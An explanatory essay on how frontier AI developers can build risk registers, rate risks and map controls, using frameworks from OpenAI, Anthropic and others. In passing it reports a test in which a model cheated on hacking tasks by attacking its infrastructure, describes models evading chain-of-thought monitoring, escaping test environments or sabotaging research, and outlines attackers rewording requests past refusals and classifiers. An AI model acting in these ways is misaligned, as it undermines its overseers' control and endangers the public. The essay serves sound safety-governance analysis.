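# Risk registers and control assurance for frontier AI safety risks

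## What a risk register records

A risk register is an organisation's record of the risks it has identified, with each risk's rating, the name of the person responsible for it, the measures that control it and the actions still planned. It is usually a table with one row per risk, kept in anything from a spreadsheet to dedicated software. Banks, builders, hospitals and government departments all have registers. Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, have risks to record that few other firms share, because some failures of their products could kill people who have never used them.

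A row in a risk register records someone's claims that a safeguard exists and that the risk is now low. Assurance is needed because either claim may be wrong or out of date. It means evidence, from someone able to judge, that the organisation manages its risks and that its safeguards work as claimed.

### The basic terms

In a café with a deep fryer, one risk is that the oil overheats and catches fire, burning a cook and closing the business for months. Controls are measures that make the fire less likely or less severe, such as a thermostat that cuts the heat, a fire blanket on the wall and a rule that nobody leaves the fryer unattended. The inherent risk is the danger with no controls in place, and the residual risk is the danger that remains with all of them in place. The risk owner is the head chef, who can shut the fryer down and would have to explain any fire to the proprietor. Assurance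 would be a report from a technician who heated the oil last month and watched the thermostat cut the heat. Without that report, the café's register could list the thermostat as fitted for years after it had stopped working.

The international vocabulary for risk management is ISO 31073, from the International Organization for Standardization. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022) reproduces it unchanged. The notes to its definitions are often more useful than the definitions. A control is any measure that "maintains and/or modifies risk", and a note adds that controls do not always have the effect that people intended or assumed. Residual risk is what remains after treatment, and it can include risk that nobody has identified. A risk owner is a "person or entity with the accountability and authority to manage risk". Both accountability and authority matter, since a company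 can easily give them to different people.

The standard's definition of risk is awkward for AI safety. It defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", and those objectives are primarily the organisation's own. A note ties objectives to the needs of every interested party, which leaves room for the public, but a company could still follow the definition and rate an attack carried out with its model mainly by the lost revenue and lawsuits. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) instead gives priority to ISO/IEC Guide 51, a safety guide that defines risk as the probability and severity of harm to people. A frontier developer's register needs that meaning too. A strategic risk is therefore one serious enough to threaten the organisation's purpose or the public, and it needs the board's attention.

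### Where registers come from, and their levels

ISO Guide 73, a 2009 vocabulary of risk management terms, defined a risk register as a "record of information about identified risks" but didn't specify what information to record. Its successor, ISO 31073, has no entry for the term. The 2009 edition of ISO 31000, the general guideline on managing risk, didn't use the term either, although organisations that follow the guideline have to document their risks. Two competent risk managers can therefore produce registers with quite different columns.

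Companies also draw on the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), an American body that publishes guidance on managing risk across an enterprise. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) cites COSO's 2017 guidance for the practice of making a senior manager responsible for each risk. The Treasury's Orange Book is the risk management guidance for British government departments. A timeline in the National Audit Office's *Overcoming challenges to managing risks in government* (2023) shows a revision in February 2020 and a new edition, with a Risk Control Framework, in May 2023. The current version, the UK government's *The Orange Book Management of Risk*, dates from June 2025 and treats risk management as integral to planning and decision-making.

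Registers also differ by level. A project register covers threats to one piece of work, such as a late delivery or a cost overrun, and closes when the work ends. Under the UK government's project delivery guidance, teams should manage risk throughout a project's life and connect that work to the organisation's wider approach. A strategic register covers risks to the whole organisation. At that level, the UK government's *Good Practice Guide Risk Reporting* calls for central risk teams to report at least quarterly. A problem can move between levels. A cyber evaluation that runs a week late is a scheduling problem for the project, but it becomes a strategic risk if the company decides to release the model without it.

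AI developers have a further level, the single model. A model's file might hold its test scores and known weaknesses, but weight theft belongs in the strategic register because a thief could take the weights of any model the company trains. Campos and colleagues connect the levels by setting the register's risk level to that of the company's riskiest model. That model may be one the public has not seen, which affects when the register needs revising. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities that Anthropic used internally from 24 February 2026 and announced on 7 April. A developer that revised its strategic register only at public announcements would have based its risk level on the wrong model for those six weeks.

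### The frontier AI risks that belong in one

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets Californian and EU law, has four categories of systemic risk. OpenAI uses this term for foreseeable and material risks of severe harm, including the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident.

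Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse means that a model helps someone design, obtain or release a weapon of one of these types, for example by making the task possible for less skilled people. Cyber offence means that a model enables large and sophisticated attacks, including attacks on critical systems. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. OpenAI includes model conduct that would amount to murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. Harmful manipulation covers influence operations and interference in elections. OpenAI says its method for assessing manipulation is at an early stage, and it expects monitoring after release to do more than tests before it, so an accurate register would contain little detail on this risk.

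These categories concern what a model can do, or help someone to do. A register also needs rows for organisational failures. One is the theft of model weights, the numerical parameters of a trained model. Anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's safeguards, so a single theft can undo the controls on both weapons and cyber misuse. OpenAI covers weight theft under its security programme, outside the four categories. Another organisational failure is an evaluation that misses a dangerous ability, which gives the company unjustified confidence. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) argue that organisational failures deserve particular attention because current model evaluations mostly do not cover them. For example, testing a model cannot reveal that too many employees have access to it.

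Employees also matter because, as Delaney and colleagues note, they may use "helpful-only" versions of a model, which lack the public version's safety filters. The paper identifies two sources of danger inside a company: a model that misbehaves on its own initiative and an insider with bad intentions. Either could sabotage AI research, cause a catastrophe directly or copy the weights out of the company. A misuse entry written with paying customers in mind would cover little of this. A register may also be short because nobody looked very hard for risks. Ziosi and colleagues report that most organisations do not systematically list the ways in which people could misuse their systems.

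### The fields of an entry

Campos and colleagues suggest that developers keep a continuously updated register with six fields for each risk:

- the risk owner, an individual who is responsible for seeing that the company manages and mitigates the risk;
- the risk level, entered twice, as inherent and as residual risk;
- key risk indicators, measurable signals that stand in for the level of a risk, such as a model's score on a test of hacking skill;
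- the status of the mitigations, with key control indicators, which are the matching signals for how well controls work;
- a mapping between the two sets of indicators, showing which control results the company must achieve at each level of risk and what residual risk it then expects;
- an action plan for the short and medium term, with timelines, responsibilities and resources.

Most of this would look familiar to a risk manager in any industry. The mapping is less usual because, unlike a column of existing controls, it commits the company in advance to the controls that a more capable model will need.

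The register has no field for the date of the last assessment or for who tested the controls. Campos and colleagues call for independent audit elsewhere in their paper, but a board member who saw only the register could not tell a control that an outsider tested last month from one that its designers described two years ago and never revisited. Both fields seem worth adding.

They also intend the register as a tool for every employee, but Delaney and colleagues warn that details of a company's defences against insiders could serve as a roadmap for a malicious insider, and they would send that information to regulators in a confidential annex. A company could let all staff see the risks, ratings and owners and restrict the details of sensitive controls, but fewer people could then notice a wrong entry.

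An illustrative register from Gomez and colleagues gives an idea of how several rows look together. They built it to show how internal auditors choose what to examine, and they do not claim that its entries are complete or accurate.

| Risk description | Rating | Trend | Last assessed |
|---|---:|---|---|
| External misuse of cyber-offensive capabilities enables catastrophic cyberattack | 15 | Rising | Q4 2025 |
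| Model weights exfiltrated by state actor enabling unrestricted model access | 15 | Steady | Q3 2025 |
| Internal misuse of unreleased model for unauthorized purposes | 8 | Steady | No date |
| Dangerous capability evaluation fails to identify material capability | 10 | Rising | No date |
| CBRN capabilities enable weapons development assistance | 15 | Rising | No date |

The ratings reflect likelihood and impact, but the table has no scale, so 15 means only "worse than 10". The table also doesn't show whether the ratings account for the controls. A sample audit plan in the same appendix gives "highest residual risk" as a reason to examine cyber evaluations, which suggests that the ratings do.

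The table's oddest feature is its missing assessment dates. Weapons assistance has the joint highest rating and a rising trend but no date, even though a trend should compare at least two assessments. The blanks may be deliberate or just placeholders in a teaching example, but in a real register they would be a reason to doubt the ratings beside them. The table also has no columns for owners or controls, and no rows for loss of control or harmful manipulation.

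The rows also depend on each other, so a reader who takes each one separately will miss some of the uncertainty. If the company's evaluations can miss a dangerous ability, its ratings for cyberattack and weapons assistance are less certain than they look, because they depend on those evaluations.

### Wording an entry and giving it an owner

"CBRN capabilities enable weapons development assistance" is a weak risk description because it leaves out who acts and who is harmed. A better entry has a cause, an event and a consequence. ISO 31073 includes all three in risk identification, and the UK government's project guidance similarly separates the cause, which is not itself a risk, from the uncertain event that follows. The weapons entry might become: "Because the model gives expert-level guidance and its filters miss disguised requests, a person with basic training learns how to make a known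 biological agent and releases it, causing mass casualties."

Stating a risk's cause, event and consequence makes an entry longer, but each part guides a different decision. The cause shows where preventive controls are needed, the event is what monitoring has to detect, and the consequence determines how severe the risk is and what response the company should prepare. For example, encryption may protect model weights against an outside hacker, but it does little against an employee who holds the keys. If an entry reads only "model weights stolen", a reader can't tell which kind of thief the company has in mind, or whether encryption is a good control.

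A serious risk may have dozens of causes, and a register with a row for every combination could be unreadable. Campos and colleagues put the detail in separate risk models, which are step-by-step scenarios of how a hazard becomes a harm, and have developers concentrate on the most severe and probable ones. The row can then list the main cause and refer to the scenarios.

If a risk has no owner, no one has the duty to act when a test score crosses a danger threshold. Residual risk also needs an owner to accept it, because ISO 31073 defines risk acceptance as an informed decision. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on structured safety arguments for frontier AI, gives an example in which a risk owner knowingly accepts that a training method will make a model more inclined to flatter its users. Without an owner, the company would carry the same risk without anyone having decided that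 the benefit is worth it.

Giving a risk several owners can be as bad as giving it none. Cyber misuse, for example, involves the team that measures the model's abilities, the team that builds the filters, the investigators who watch for abuse and the executives who approve the launch. If all four own the risk, each can reasonably assume that another is overseeing all of it. The usual remedy is to have one owner for the risk and separate owners for the controls and actions. The risk's owner needs enough seniority to settle disagreements between the teams.

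Published documents seldom show whether developers assign an owner to each risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a scoring exercise, gave NVIDIA 50% on the criterion that every key risk should have a clearly defined owner. NVIDIA's framework refers to clear roles and to teams with the authority to intervene in launch decisions, but does not identify any risk owners. OpenAI assigns responsibility to legal entities. An American company is responsible for compliance with the Californian law, and the board of an Irish subsidiary oversees systemic risk for EU purposes. Either developer may well have named owners in its internal records, but an outsider cannot tell.

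Campos and colleagues add that the chief risk officer, the executive who runs the risk process and challenges other managers' decisions, should not own the risks. Otherwise the same person would be making decisions about a risk and giving independent advice on them.

### What developers publish instead

No frontier developer appears to have published its internal register, although a thorough search might find one. Outsiders have to infer the contents from four kinds of document.

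A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. It sets out risk categories, capability thresholds (levels of model ability that require stated safeguards) and a procedure for deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. In effect, it gives the rules for filling in a risk register but not the entries. A framework can also cover responsibility. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), from METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, includes a section on defining responsibilities. A framework typically lacks the current rating of each risk and a dated plan of action.

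System cards provide more direct evidence. A developer publishes one when it launches a model, with its test results and a description of its safeguards. The card covers one model at one moment, so it does not track risks that span several models or change after launch. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* also criticizes system cards for leaving much of the reasoning about residual risk implicit, whereas developers in safety-critical industries would document every action they took on it.

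Under the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which binds only the companies that sign it, a developer must give the European AI Office a Model Report describing how it uses the model, including to develop or oversee other models, and all its security measures. OpenAI also documents why it considers a model's risks acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification might fail. Recording those conditions is valuable because it shows what would have to change for the rating to change. OpenAI has committed to deciding every six months whether the report on its most capable models needs an update. It will not consider an update necessary if the model's abilities have not materially changed, if a more capable model is due within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the Code.

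Anthropic's Risk Reports are a newer form of risk record. Delaney and colleagues treat the February 2026 report as a leading example of current practice, and cite it for the threat that an AI system might sabotage work inside the company. Building on such reports, they propose indicators of means (what a model or an insider could do), motive (signs that they might want to do it) and opportunity (the access they have). These indicators would fill much of a register's evidence column, but they do not cover who owns each risk or when unfinished safeguards are due.

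Legislation only partly closes these gaps. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish a framework, follow it, and report on risks from internal use every three months or on another reasonable schedule. New York's RAISE Act is substantially identical. But Delaney and colleagues point out that neither law sets a minimum standard for the plan, so developers have wide discretion over what their reports contain.

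### A worked entry

The cyberattack row from Gomez and colleagues, with its description unchanged, can be expanded into a full entry for an imaginary developer. The cause and consequence below draw on OpenAI's account of cyber offence and its figures for severe harm. The choice of owner needs some justification.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Description | External misuse of cyber-offensive capabilities enables catastrophic cyberattack |
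| Cause | A model available to outside users can find and exploit software weaknesses at scale, and the developer's safeguards fail to stop a malicious user from drawing on that ability |
| Consequence | Attackers disable or damage critical systems, with more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in losses from a single incident |
| Owner | The chief product officer, by name |

The word "external" in the description excludes an employee who misuses an unreleased model and a model that attacks a target on its own initiative. Each of these risks needs its own row because the controls differ. An attacker who runs stolen weights is harder to classify. The consequence is the same, but the filters and account bans that protect against a paying customer have no effect, so the theft belongs in the row on model weights, with a cross-reference here.

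In this imaginary company, the chief product officer has the authority that the definition of a risk owner requires, because that person decides who gets access to which model and can withdraw it. The chief information security officer is a less suitable owner because that job is mainly to protect the company's own systems, and the victims of this attack are elsewhere. The head of the team that builds the filters knows the controls best but probably cannot hold back a launch. The chief product officer also answers for sales, which is a drawback and a strong reason for someone else to check the rating.

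## Rating a risk

The cyberattack entry has a cause, a consequence and an owner, but no rating. Most organisations would give it a score from a risk matrix. Frontier AI developers mostly publish ratings based on what their models can do instead. With either method, a company can avoid estimating the probability of a catastrophe. That is the number a board most needs, but nobody can yet calculate it with much confidence.

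### The five-by-five matrix

A risk matrix is a grid with five bands of likelihood and five of severity. The assessor picks a band of each and multiplies their numbers to get a score between 1 and 25, which organisations often colour green, amber or red. For example, a likelihood of 3 and a severity of 5 give a score of 15. Gomez and colleagues also scored cyberattack 15 in their illustrative register, which on a scale like this one could only come from a 3 and a 5.

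Expected harm is probability times severity, using actual quantities rather than bands. If an accident has a 1% chance of happening in a year and would kill 200 people, the expected harm is two deaths a year. The band numbers in a matrix are ordinal, so they give an order but not an amount. Severity 4 is worse than severity 2, but not necessarily twice as bad. Multiplying band numbers therefore doesn't measure any particular quantity.

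*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) attributes the popularity of risk matrices to their simplicity, their traffic-light colours and decades of use. People also recommend matrices when little or no data is available, as is usual with frontier AI.

### Cox's critique

In 2008 the risk analyst Tony Cox published a mathematical critique of risk matrices that other researchers still build on. To see the main problem, suppose probability and severity both run from 0 to 1, and the matrix divides each scale into five equal bands.

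| Risk | Probability | Severity | Bands | Score | Expected harm |
|---|---:|---:|---|---:|---:|
| A | 0.39 | 0.39 | 2 and 2 | 4 | 0.1521 |
| B | 0.01 | 0.81 | 1 and 5 | 5 | 0.0081 |

Risk B gets the higher score, yet A's expected harm is about 19 times B's. The bands cause this error because both of A's values are just below the top of band 2, while B's probability of 0.01 falls in the same band as a probability of 0.19 would. A company that spent its safety budget in order of score would wrongly address B before A.

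Two risks with the same score can also have very different expected harms. A risk at (0.21, 0.21) scores 4, as A does, but A's expected harm is more than three times as large. Cox called this range compression. He found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share, sometimes less than 10%, of randomly chosen pairs of risks.

Matrices do worst when the more severe risks are also the less likely ones. A random ranking can then beat the matrix, as the blog Eight to Late (2009) explains in its walk through Cox's proof. In a two-by-two matrix with the dividing line at 0.5 on both scales, a risk is low if both its values fall below the line and medium if only one is above it. If every risk's probability and severity add up to 0.75, a risk at (0.375, 0.375) is low, with an expected harm of about 0.14, and a risk at (0.65, 0.10) is medium, with an expected harm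 of 0.065. Every low risk in this example has a higher expected harm than any medium one, so the matrix gets every comparison between the two wrong, while a coin toss would get half of them right.

A frontier developer's register probably has this pattern, at least roughly. People often try to use chatbots for petty fraud, and very few attempt a biological attack.

Unequal bands help with part of the problem. In one version of the UK's National Risk Register, each likelihood band covered probabilities five times greater than the band below, so the scale could separate a rare event from a very rare one. But multiplying the band numbers on such a scale can rank risks in the wrong order. If each severity band is also five times worse than the last, a risk in likelihood band 1 and severity band 5 has about five times the expected harm of a risk in likelihood band 2 and severity band 3. Multiplication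 scores the first risk 5 and the second 6, while addition gives 6 and 5, which is the correct order. Organisations that multiply on a scale like this will tend to underrate the unlikely catastrophes that a strategic register is meant to catch.

### The top severity band

The highest severity band has no upper limit. A company might reasonably start it at OpenAI's threshold for systemic risk, which is more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. An attack that killed 60 people and one that killed 6 million would then both be rated 5 for severity. If each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in a year, they would have the same risk score, but the expected harm would be 0.06 deaths a year for the first and 6,000 for the second.

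OpenAI's own documents show how far harm can exceed that line. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an older and partly overlapping safety policy, counts harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. That financial threshold is at least a hundred times the one in the other definition. A developer that uses a matrix could add more bands at the top, or write its estimate of the worst plausible outcome beside the score.

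### What matrices are good for

Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, who examined Cox's concern using a public health case, accept that a matrix can promote useful discussion about which risks are high and which are low. I think this is right up to a point, because the argument over the bands is often more useful than the score.

If a security engineer puts a cyberattack in band 2 and a threat analyst puts it in band 4, they disagree about attackers or safeguards, and the company needs to settle that disagreement.

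Ziosi and colleagues warn that quantitative scores can compress uncertainty and create a false sense of precision. A developer that put the annual chance of losing control of a model at 3.7%, for example, would be claiming knowledge that it doesn't have. The EU Code of Practice accepts several formats, including a plain label such as "moderate", a matrix and a probability distribution. A sensible compromise is to use a matrix to sort risks roughly and to keep the underlying estimates, with their ranges, in the register so that anyone comparing two risks can check them.

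### Risk tolerance

A risk tolerance is the most risk that an organisation, or its regulator, will accept. Without one, a board can use ratings to rank risks but not to tell whether any of them is too high.

The US Federal Aviation Administration requires failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing to occur less than once per billion flight hours. Campos and colleagues convert this to one catastrophe in 114,155 years of continuous flight. The British nuclear industry has two limits. A risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between the two, operators must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

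Frontier AI has no agreed risk tolerance, partly because no one with the authority to set one has done so. Campos and colleagues think regulators should set it through a democratic process, as they do for aircraft. In early 2025 they found no AI developer that had stated its own tolerance in terms of probability and severity. Each developer's choice of safeguards still implied a tolerance, but outsiders couldn't tell what it was. As an example of an explicit tolerance, they suggest a chance of no more than 10% a year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. A developer that only just met this limit could expect such damage about once a decade. Many people would find that limit far too high, and stating it explicitly would let them object.

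AI also lacks a natural unit of exposure. Aviation regulators can count flight hours across a whole fleet because one hour of flight is much like another. Hours of AI use vary far more, since editing essays has little in common with probing a power company's network.

Developers also disagree about what to compare a model with. Many assess marginal risk, the extra risk a model adds to some baseline. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the baseline may be human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's previous model or a competitor's model. If every company compares its new model with the latest ones on the market, each release can appear to add little risk while the total keeps rising. A fixed baseline avoids this. For example, when OpenAI assesses how much a model helps with biological weapons, it compares the model with the tools available in 2021.

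The industry may be moving towards common limits. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that on 30 November OpenAI called for industry-wide limits on how far AI can surpass human abilities. The first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. One reason OpenAI gave for common standards was that its own pause in September had hurt its competitive position. A shared limit would make companies easier to compare, but it would not specify how likely a catastrophe is.

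### What blocks a numerical estimate

To compare a risk with a tolerance like aviation's, a developer needs a probability. Ziosi and colleagues describe several obstacles to estimating one. Historical data are sparse for unlikely, severe events, and there are no relevant data for loss of control. Databases of AI incidents rely on voluntary reports, so they overrepresent events that attracted attention. Companies can ask experts for estimates instead, but researchers have barely studied how well this works for frontier AI.

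Combining the evidence is also hard. A developer may have test scores, usage records, incident reports and uplift studies, which measure how much a model improves people's ability to cause harm. No established method turns these into one probability. A single risk may also consist of many interacting scenarios, and an assessor who models only the most obvious one will probably underestimate the risk. Most developers' frameworks also don't explain how to add up different risks, so a company could accept five risks one at a time without asking whether the total was acceptable.

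These obstacles are less severe for cyberattacks than for loss of control. Ziosi and colleagues describe a method that starts with a representative attack, breaks it into steps and estimates how often each step succeeds without AI. Researchers then use benchmark results to estimate how much a model changes each step, and combine the steps into an overall figure. They have applied the method to nine cyber risk models. The results depend heavily on expert judgement, but readers can see which assumptions they disagree with.

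OpenAI says it estimates the probability and severity of harm from cyber offence, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control. Its governance framework doesn't include these probabilities. OpenAI instead publishes descriptions of what a model can do.

### Capability thresholds

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two capability thresholds. High means that a model significantly increases existing routes to severe harm, and Critical means that it creates a meaningful risk of a new route with no ready precedent. The definitions differ by category:

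| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Helps someone with basic technical training create a known threat | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the full engineering or synthesis cycle without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or devises and executes new kinds of attack from a high-level goal |
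| AI self-improvement | Has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, for example by producing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

A model rated High needs adequate safeguards before release. A model rated Critical also needs them during development, because it could cause harm before any customer has access to it.

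The newer governance framework has three tiers. For cyber offence and for biological and chemical weapons, Tiers 2 and 3 closely follow the definitions of High and Critical, and Tier 1 covers models that offer little more than public sources do. OpenAI also has three tiers for loss of control, but it calls them exploratory except where they concern self-improvement. A model at Tier 2 for loss of control can reliably evade detection, including by people or software reading its chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces as it works. This tier is hard to test because a model that evaluators don't catch evading detection may be unable to do so or may have succeeded.

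Anthropic's CB-1 category covers a model's help with known chemical and biological weapons, and CB-2 covers its help with novel ones. Google DeepMind defines critical capability levels as those at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without mitigations. Google DeepMind and OpenAI use "critical" differently, so an outsider can't compare their ratings by label. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* also stresses that each company's policy is distinct, though most share features such as conditions for halting development. Ziosi and colleagues found that some companies treat a threshold as a point at which to stop, while others treat it as one of several points at which to add safeguards.

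### Key risk indicators

Developers rely on key risk indicators because nobody can directly observe that a model "removes bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". They choose in advance the value of each indicator that will count as a warning. OpenAI uses automated tests, each with an "indicative threshold". It can follow up a worrying result with slower and more expensive work, such as laboratory studies or attempts by experts to misuse the model.

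An indicator is useful only if its value tracks the harm. Campos and colleagues suggest asking a panel of experts which hacking task a model would have to complete before a criminal group's chance of planting malware in a large American company rose by 10 percentage points. The task's score is then explicitly linked to a real event. Many published benchmarks have no such link, so a rise from 60% to 80% on one of them could mean a large increase in risk or almost none.

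Indicators can also become less informative over time. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the Astra model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. A perfect score doesn't show how far the model's ability might extend beyond the test. OpenAI was also concerned about contamination, meaning that the model may have seen test material in training, and built a replacement test from 20 serious vulnerabilities disclosed more recently. Someone reading a register that recorded only "100%" would not learn of either problem.

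### From what a model can do to how high the risk is

Capability is one part of a risk. Misuse also requires someone who wants to cause the harm, gets access to the model, gets past its safeguards and completes the steps that the model can't help with. Suppose two companies have equally capable models, and one lets only 200 vetted security firms use its model while the other publishes the weights. Both models are at the same capability threshold, but the second company has created a much larger risk. Ziosi and colleagues similarly criticize capability thresholds for capturing the possibility of harm but often neglecting the context in which it would happen.

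For loss of control, a model's tendencies also matter. OpenAI set up tests in which a model facing very hard hacking tasks could cheat by attacking the surrounding infrastructure. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried to do so in 56% of the tests, and the more capable Astra never did. If these results hold outside the laboratory, Astra is less dangerous than GPT-5.6 Sol in this respect, despite being more capable. That is far from certain, because the tests were simulations that OpenAI designed and ran itself.

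A threshold doesn't determine how severe a risk is. OpenAI uses nearly the same description of dangerous cyber ability in both of its frameworks, but one defines severe harm as 50 or more deaths and the other as thousands, and the description fits both definitions.

Still, capability thresholds have the advantage that a developer can test a model before release, whereas it may learn about attackers' intentions only after an attack. A model that cannot help with a weapon adds little risk by that route, whoever has access to it. Thresholds are therefore better for deciding when a company needs safeguards than for estimating how much risk it has. OpenAI's more recent practice seems to reflect this. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes separate safety reviews for research, internal use and public release, in which the company asks whether its protections are sufficient for both the model's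 capabilities and its access.

### When a company cannot rule a threshold out

Even the claim that a model lacks an ability is uncertain. Testers may use poor prompts or weak tools, and someone may later find a better way to draw the ability out. OpenAI therefore treats a test result as a lower bound on what a model can do. It also says it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence.

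This rule exists because the two possible mistakes differ greatly in how much harm they do. Suppose that missing a dangerous ability would do 50 times as much harm as taking unnecessary precautions. The company should then take precautions whenever the probability that the model has the ability exceeds 1 in 51, or about 2%. The figure of 50 is invented, but for a risk of mass casualties the true ratio could easily be higher.

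OpenAI applied the rule on 6 August 2026. It announced the next day, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra. It paused internal work with the model wherever that work did not meet stricter security requirements. By 1 September it had more evidence, including a working attack chain against a hardened browser, and concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. If OpenAI had waited for that evidence, it would have spent over three weeks developing a Critical model under weaker controls.

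Precautions are expensive, though. After the August decision, OpenAI extended its monitoring to all use of Astra with tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the overhead at roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the monitored models. If a company applied the rule to every remote possibility, the expense would soon give it strong reasons to abandon the rule.

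The rule's weak point is that "rule out" is imprecise. If every test gives only a lower bound, no set of tests can exclude an ability, so someone has to decide how much doubt is enough to trigger the rule. OpenAI leaves this to a holistic judgement of all the evidence. Under its Preparedness Framework, the internal group that reviews the results may conclude that a model is below a threshold if the automated tests did not reach their warning levels. That standard is easier to meet than ruling the ability out. A company could make the rule firmer by stating how probable the ability must be for the rule to apply.

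A register should also distinguish between "crossed" and "not ruled out" when rating a risk against a threshold. Both ratings may lead to the same safeguards, but a later test showing that the threshold was not crossed would contradict a "crossed" rating, whereas it would resolve the uncertainty behind a "not ruled out" rating.

### Rating the worked entry

The imaginary developer can now rate its inherent cyberattack risk. Every number in this example is invented except the 50 deaths and $1 billion, which come from OpenAI's definition.

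| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Likelihood | 8% a year, with expert estimates from 2% to 20%; band 4, which covers 5% to 25% |
| Severity | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses; band 5 |
| Matrix score | 20 |
| Key risk indicator | Working attacks on two of six hardened test systems, one of them after a human hint |
| Capability threshold | High confirmed; Critical not ruled out, so the company applies the Critical safeguards |
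| Risk tolerance | 0.1% a year |

The score of 20 depends on which expert estimate is used. The lowest, 2%, falls in band 3 and would give a score of 15. The score also doesn't reflect the size of the worst attacks. If a typical attack in this category cost $5 billion, the expected loss would be $400 million a year. If one attack in a hundred cost $500 billion instead, the expected loss would roughly double to $800 million, but the score would still be 20.

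The threshold rating comes from the test results. The model can automate attacks on ordinary targets, which is enough for High. The evidence falls short of Critical because two successes out of six, one of them with human help, do not amount to "many" hardened systems. But the testers had limited time, and a determined attacker might get more out of the model, so the company applies the "cannot rule out" rule. If the number of criminal groups seeking such a model doubled, the likelihood estimate should rise, but this rating would stay the same.

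To work out how much its controls must reduce a risk, the company needs its estimate and its tolerance. The score and the threshold don't show this. If the estimate is 8% a year and the tolerance is 0.1%, the controls must make a catastrophic attack 80 times less likely. Even on the lowest expert estimate, they must make it 20 times less likely.

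## Linking risks to controls and estimating what remains

The imaginary developer needs controls that make a catastrophic cyberattack 80 times less likely. To find out whether it has them, it must know where each control acts on the path from a customer's account to a damaged power grid, how often each one fails, and whether they tend to fail together. Accounting for controls failing together can change the estimated reduction in likelihood by a factor of 50, but the register that Campos and colleagues propose has no field for it.

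### Drawing the chain as a bow-tie

A bow-tie diagram shows one risk on a single page. The event at which the organisation loses control of the danger is in the middle. In the cyberattack entry, a malicious user obtains a working attack on a critical system from the model. Lines run from each cause on the left to this event, and from the event to each consequence on the right. Controls appear as bars across the lines.

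Engineers in nuclear power and aviation use a more detailed version of each half. A fault tree works backward from a failure to its causes, and an event tree works forward from an event to its possible outcomes. Campos and colleagues want AI developers to apply similar methods and break each scenario into steps they can measure. For an attacker who is a paying customer, the steps might be:

1. The attacker opens an account. Customer checks may expose a false identity.
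2. The attacker asks for help with an attack. The model may refuse, because the developer trained it to.
3. The attacker rewords the request until the model complies. A misuse classifier, which is separate software that reads requests and answers, may block the answer.
4. The attacker obtains a working attack. This is the middle of the bow-tie.
5. The attacker tests and adapts it over several days, with more help from the model. Monitoring may reveal the pattern, and the company can then suspend the account.
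6. The attacker strikes. With enough warning, the developer's incident response team can alert the target and help the software's maker fix the flaw.

A thief who copies the model's weights can reach the same central event while bypassing the controls in steps 1 to 3 and the monitoring in step 5. Weight theft has its own row in the register, but the diagram should still show this path. Otherwise a reader would assume that every attacker must pass every control. A model that breaks out of a test environment and attacks a real system needs a separate bow-tie, because no customer is involved and the main barrier is the isolation of the environment.

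### Controls that prevent, detect and limit harm

Preventive controls stop a harmful event from happening, detective controls reveal that it is happening, and limiting controls reduce the damage. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier AI developers, has published a report on its members' safeguards that describes their weaknesses fairly openly. The report does not cover organisational security, which includes most of the measures that protect model weights.

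| Control | Main job | Typical weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Customer checks | Prevent | False identities, or a legitimate customer whose account someone hijacks |
| Trained refusals | Prevent | Reworded requests; further training on a few dozen harmful examples can undo them |
| Misuse classifiers | Detect and prevent | Requests split into harmless-looking steps or spread over several accounts |
| Monitoring | Detect | May raise the alarm too late |
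| Isolation of test environments | Prevent and limit | One wrong setting can open a way out |
| Protection of model weights | Prevent | Employees who have legitimate access |
| Incident response | Limit | Depends on someone detecting the problem; cannot recall stolen weights |

Detection reduces risk only if someone acts on it in time. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists after-the-fact monitoring separately from measures that block an action, such as sandboxing (running a model in a closed environment) and weight security. It also assesses reversible and irreversible threats separately. The distinctions are related because an alarm that comes an hour late may be good enough if a model has inserted bad code that engineers can remove, but it is too late if the weights have been copied out of the company's systems.

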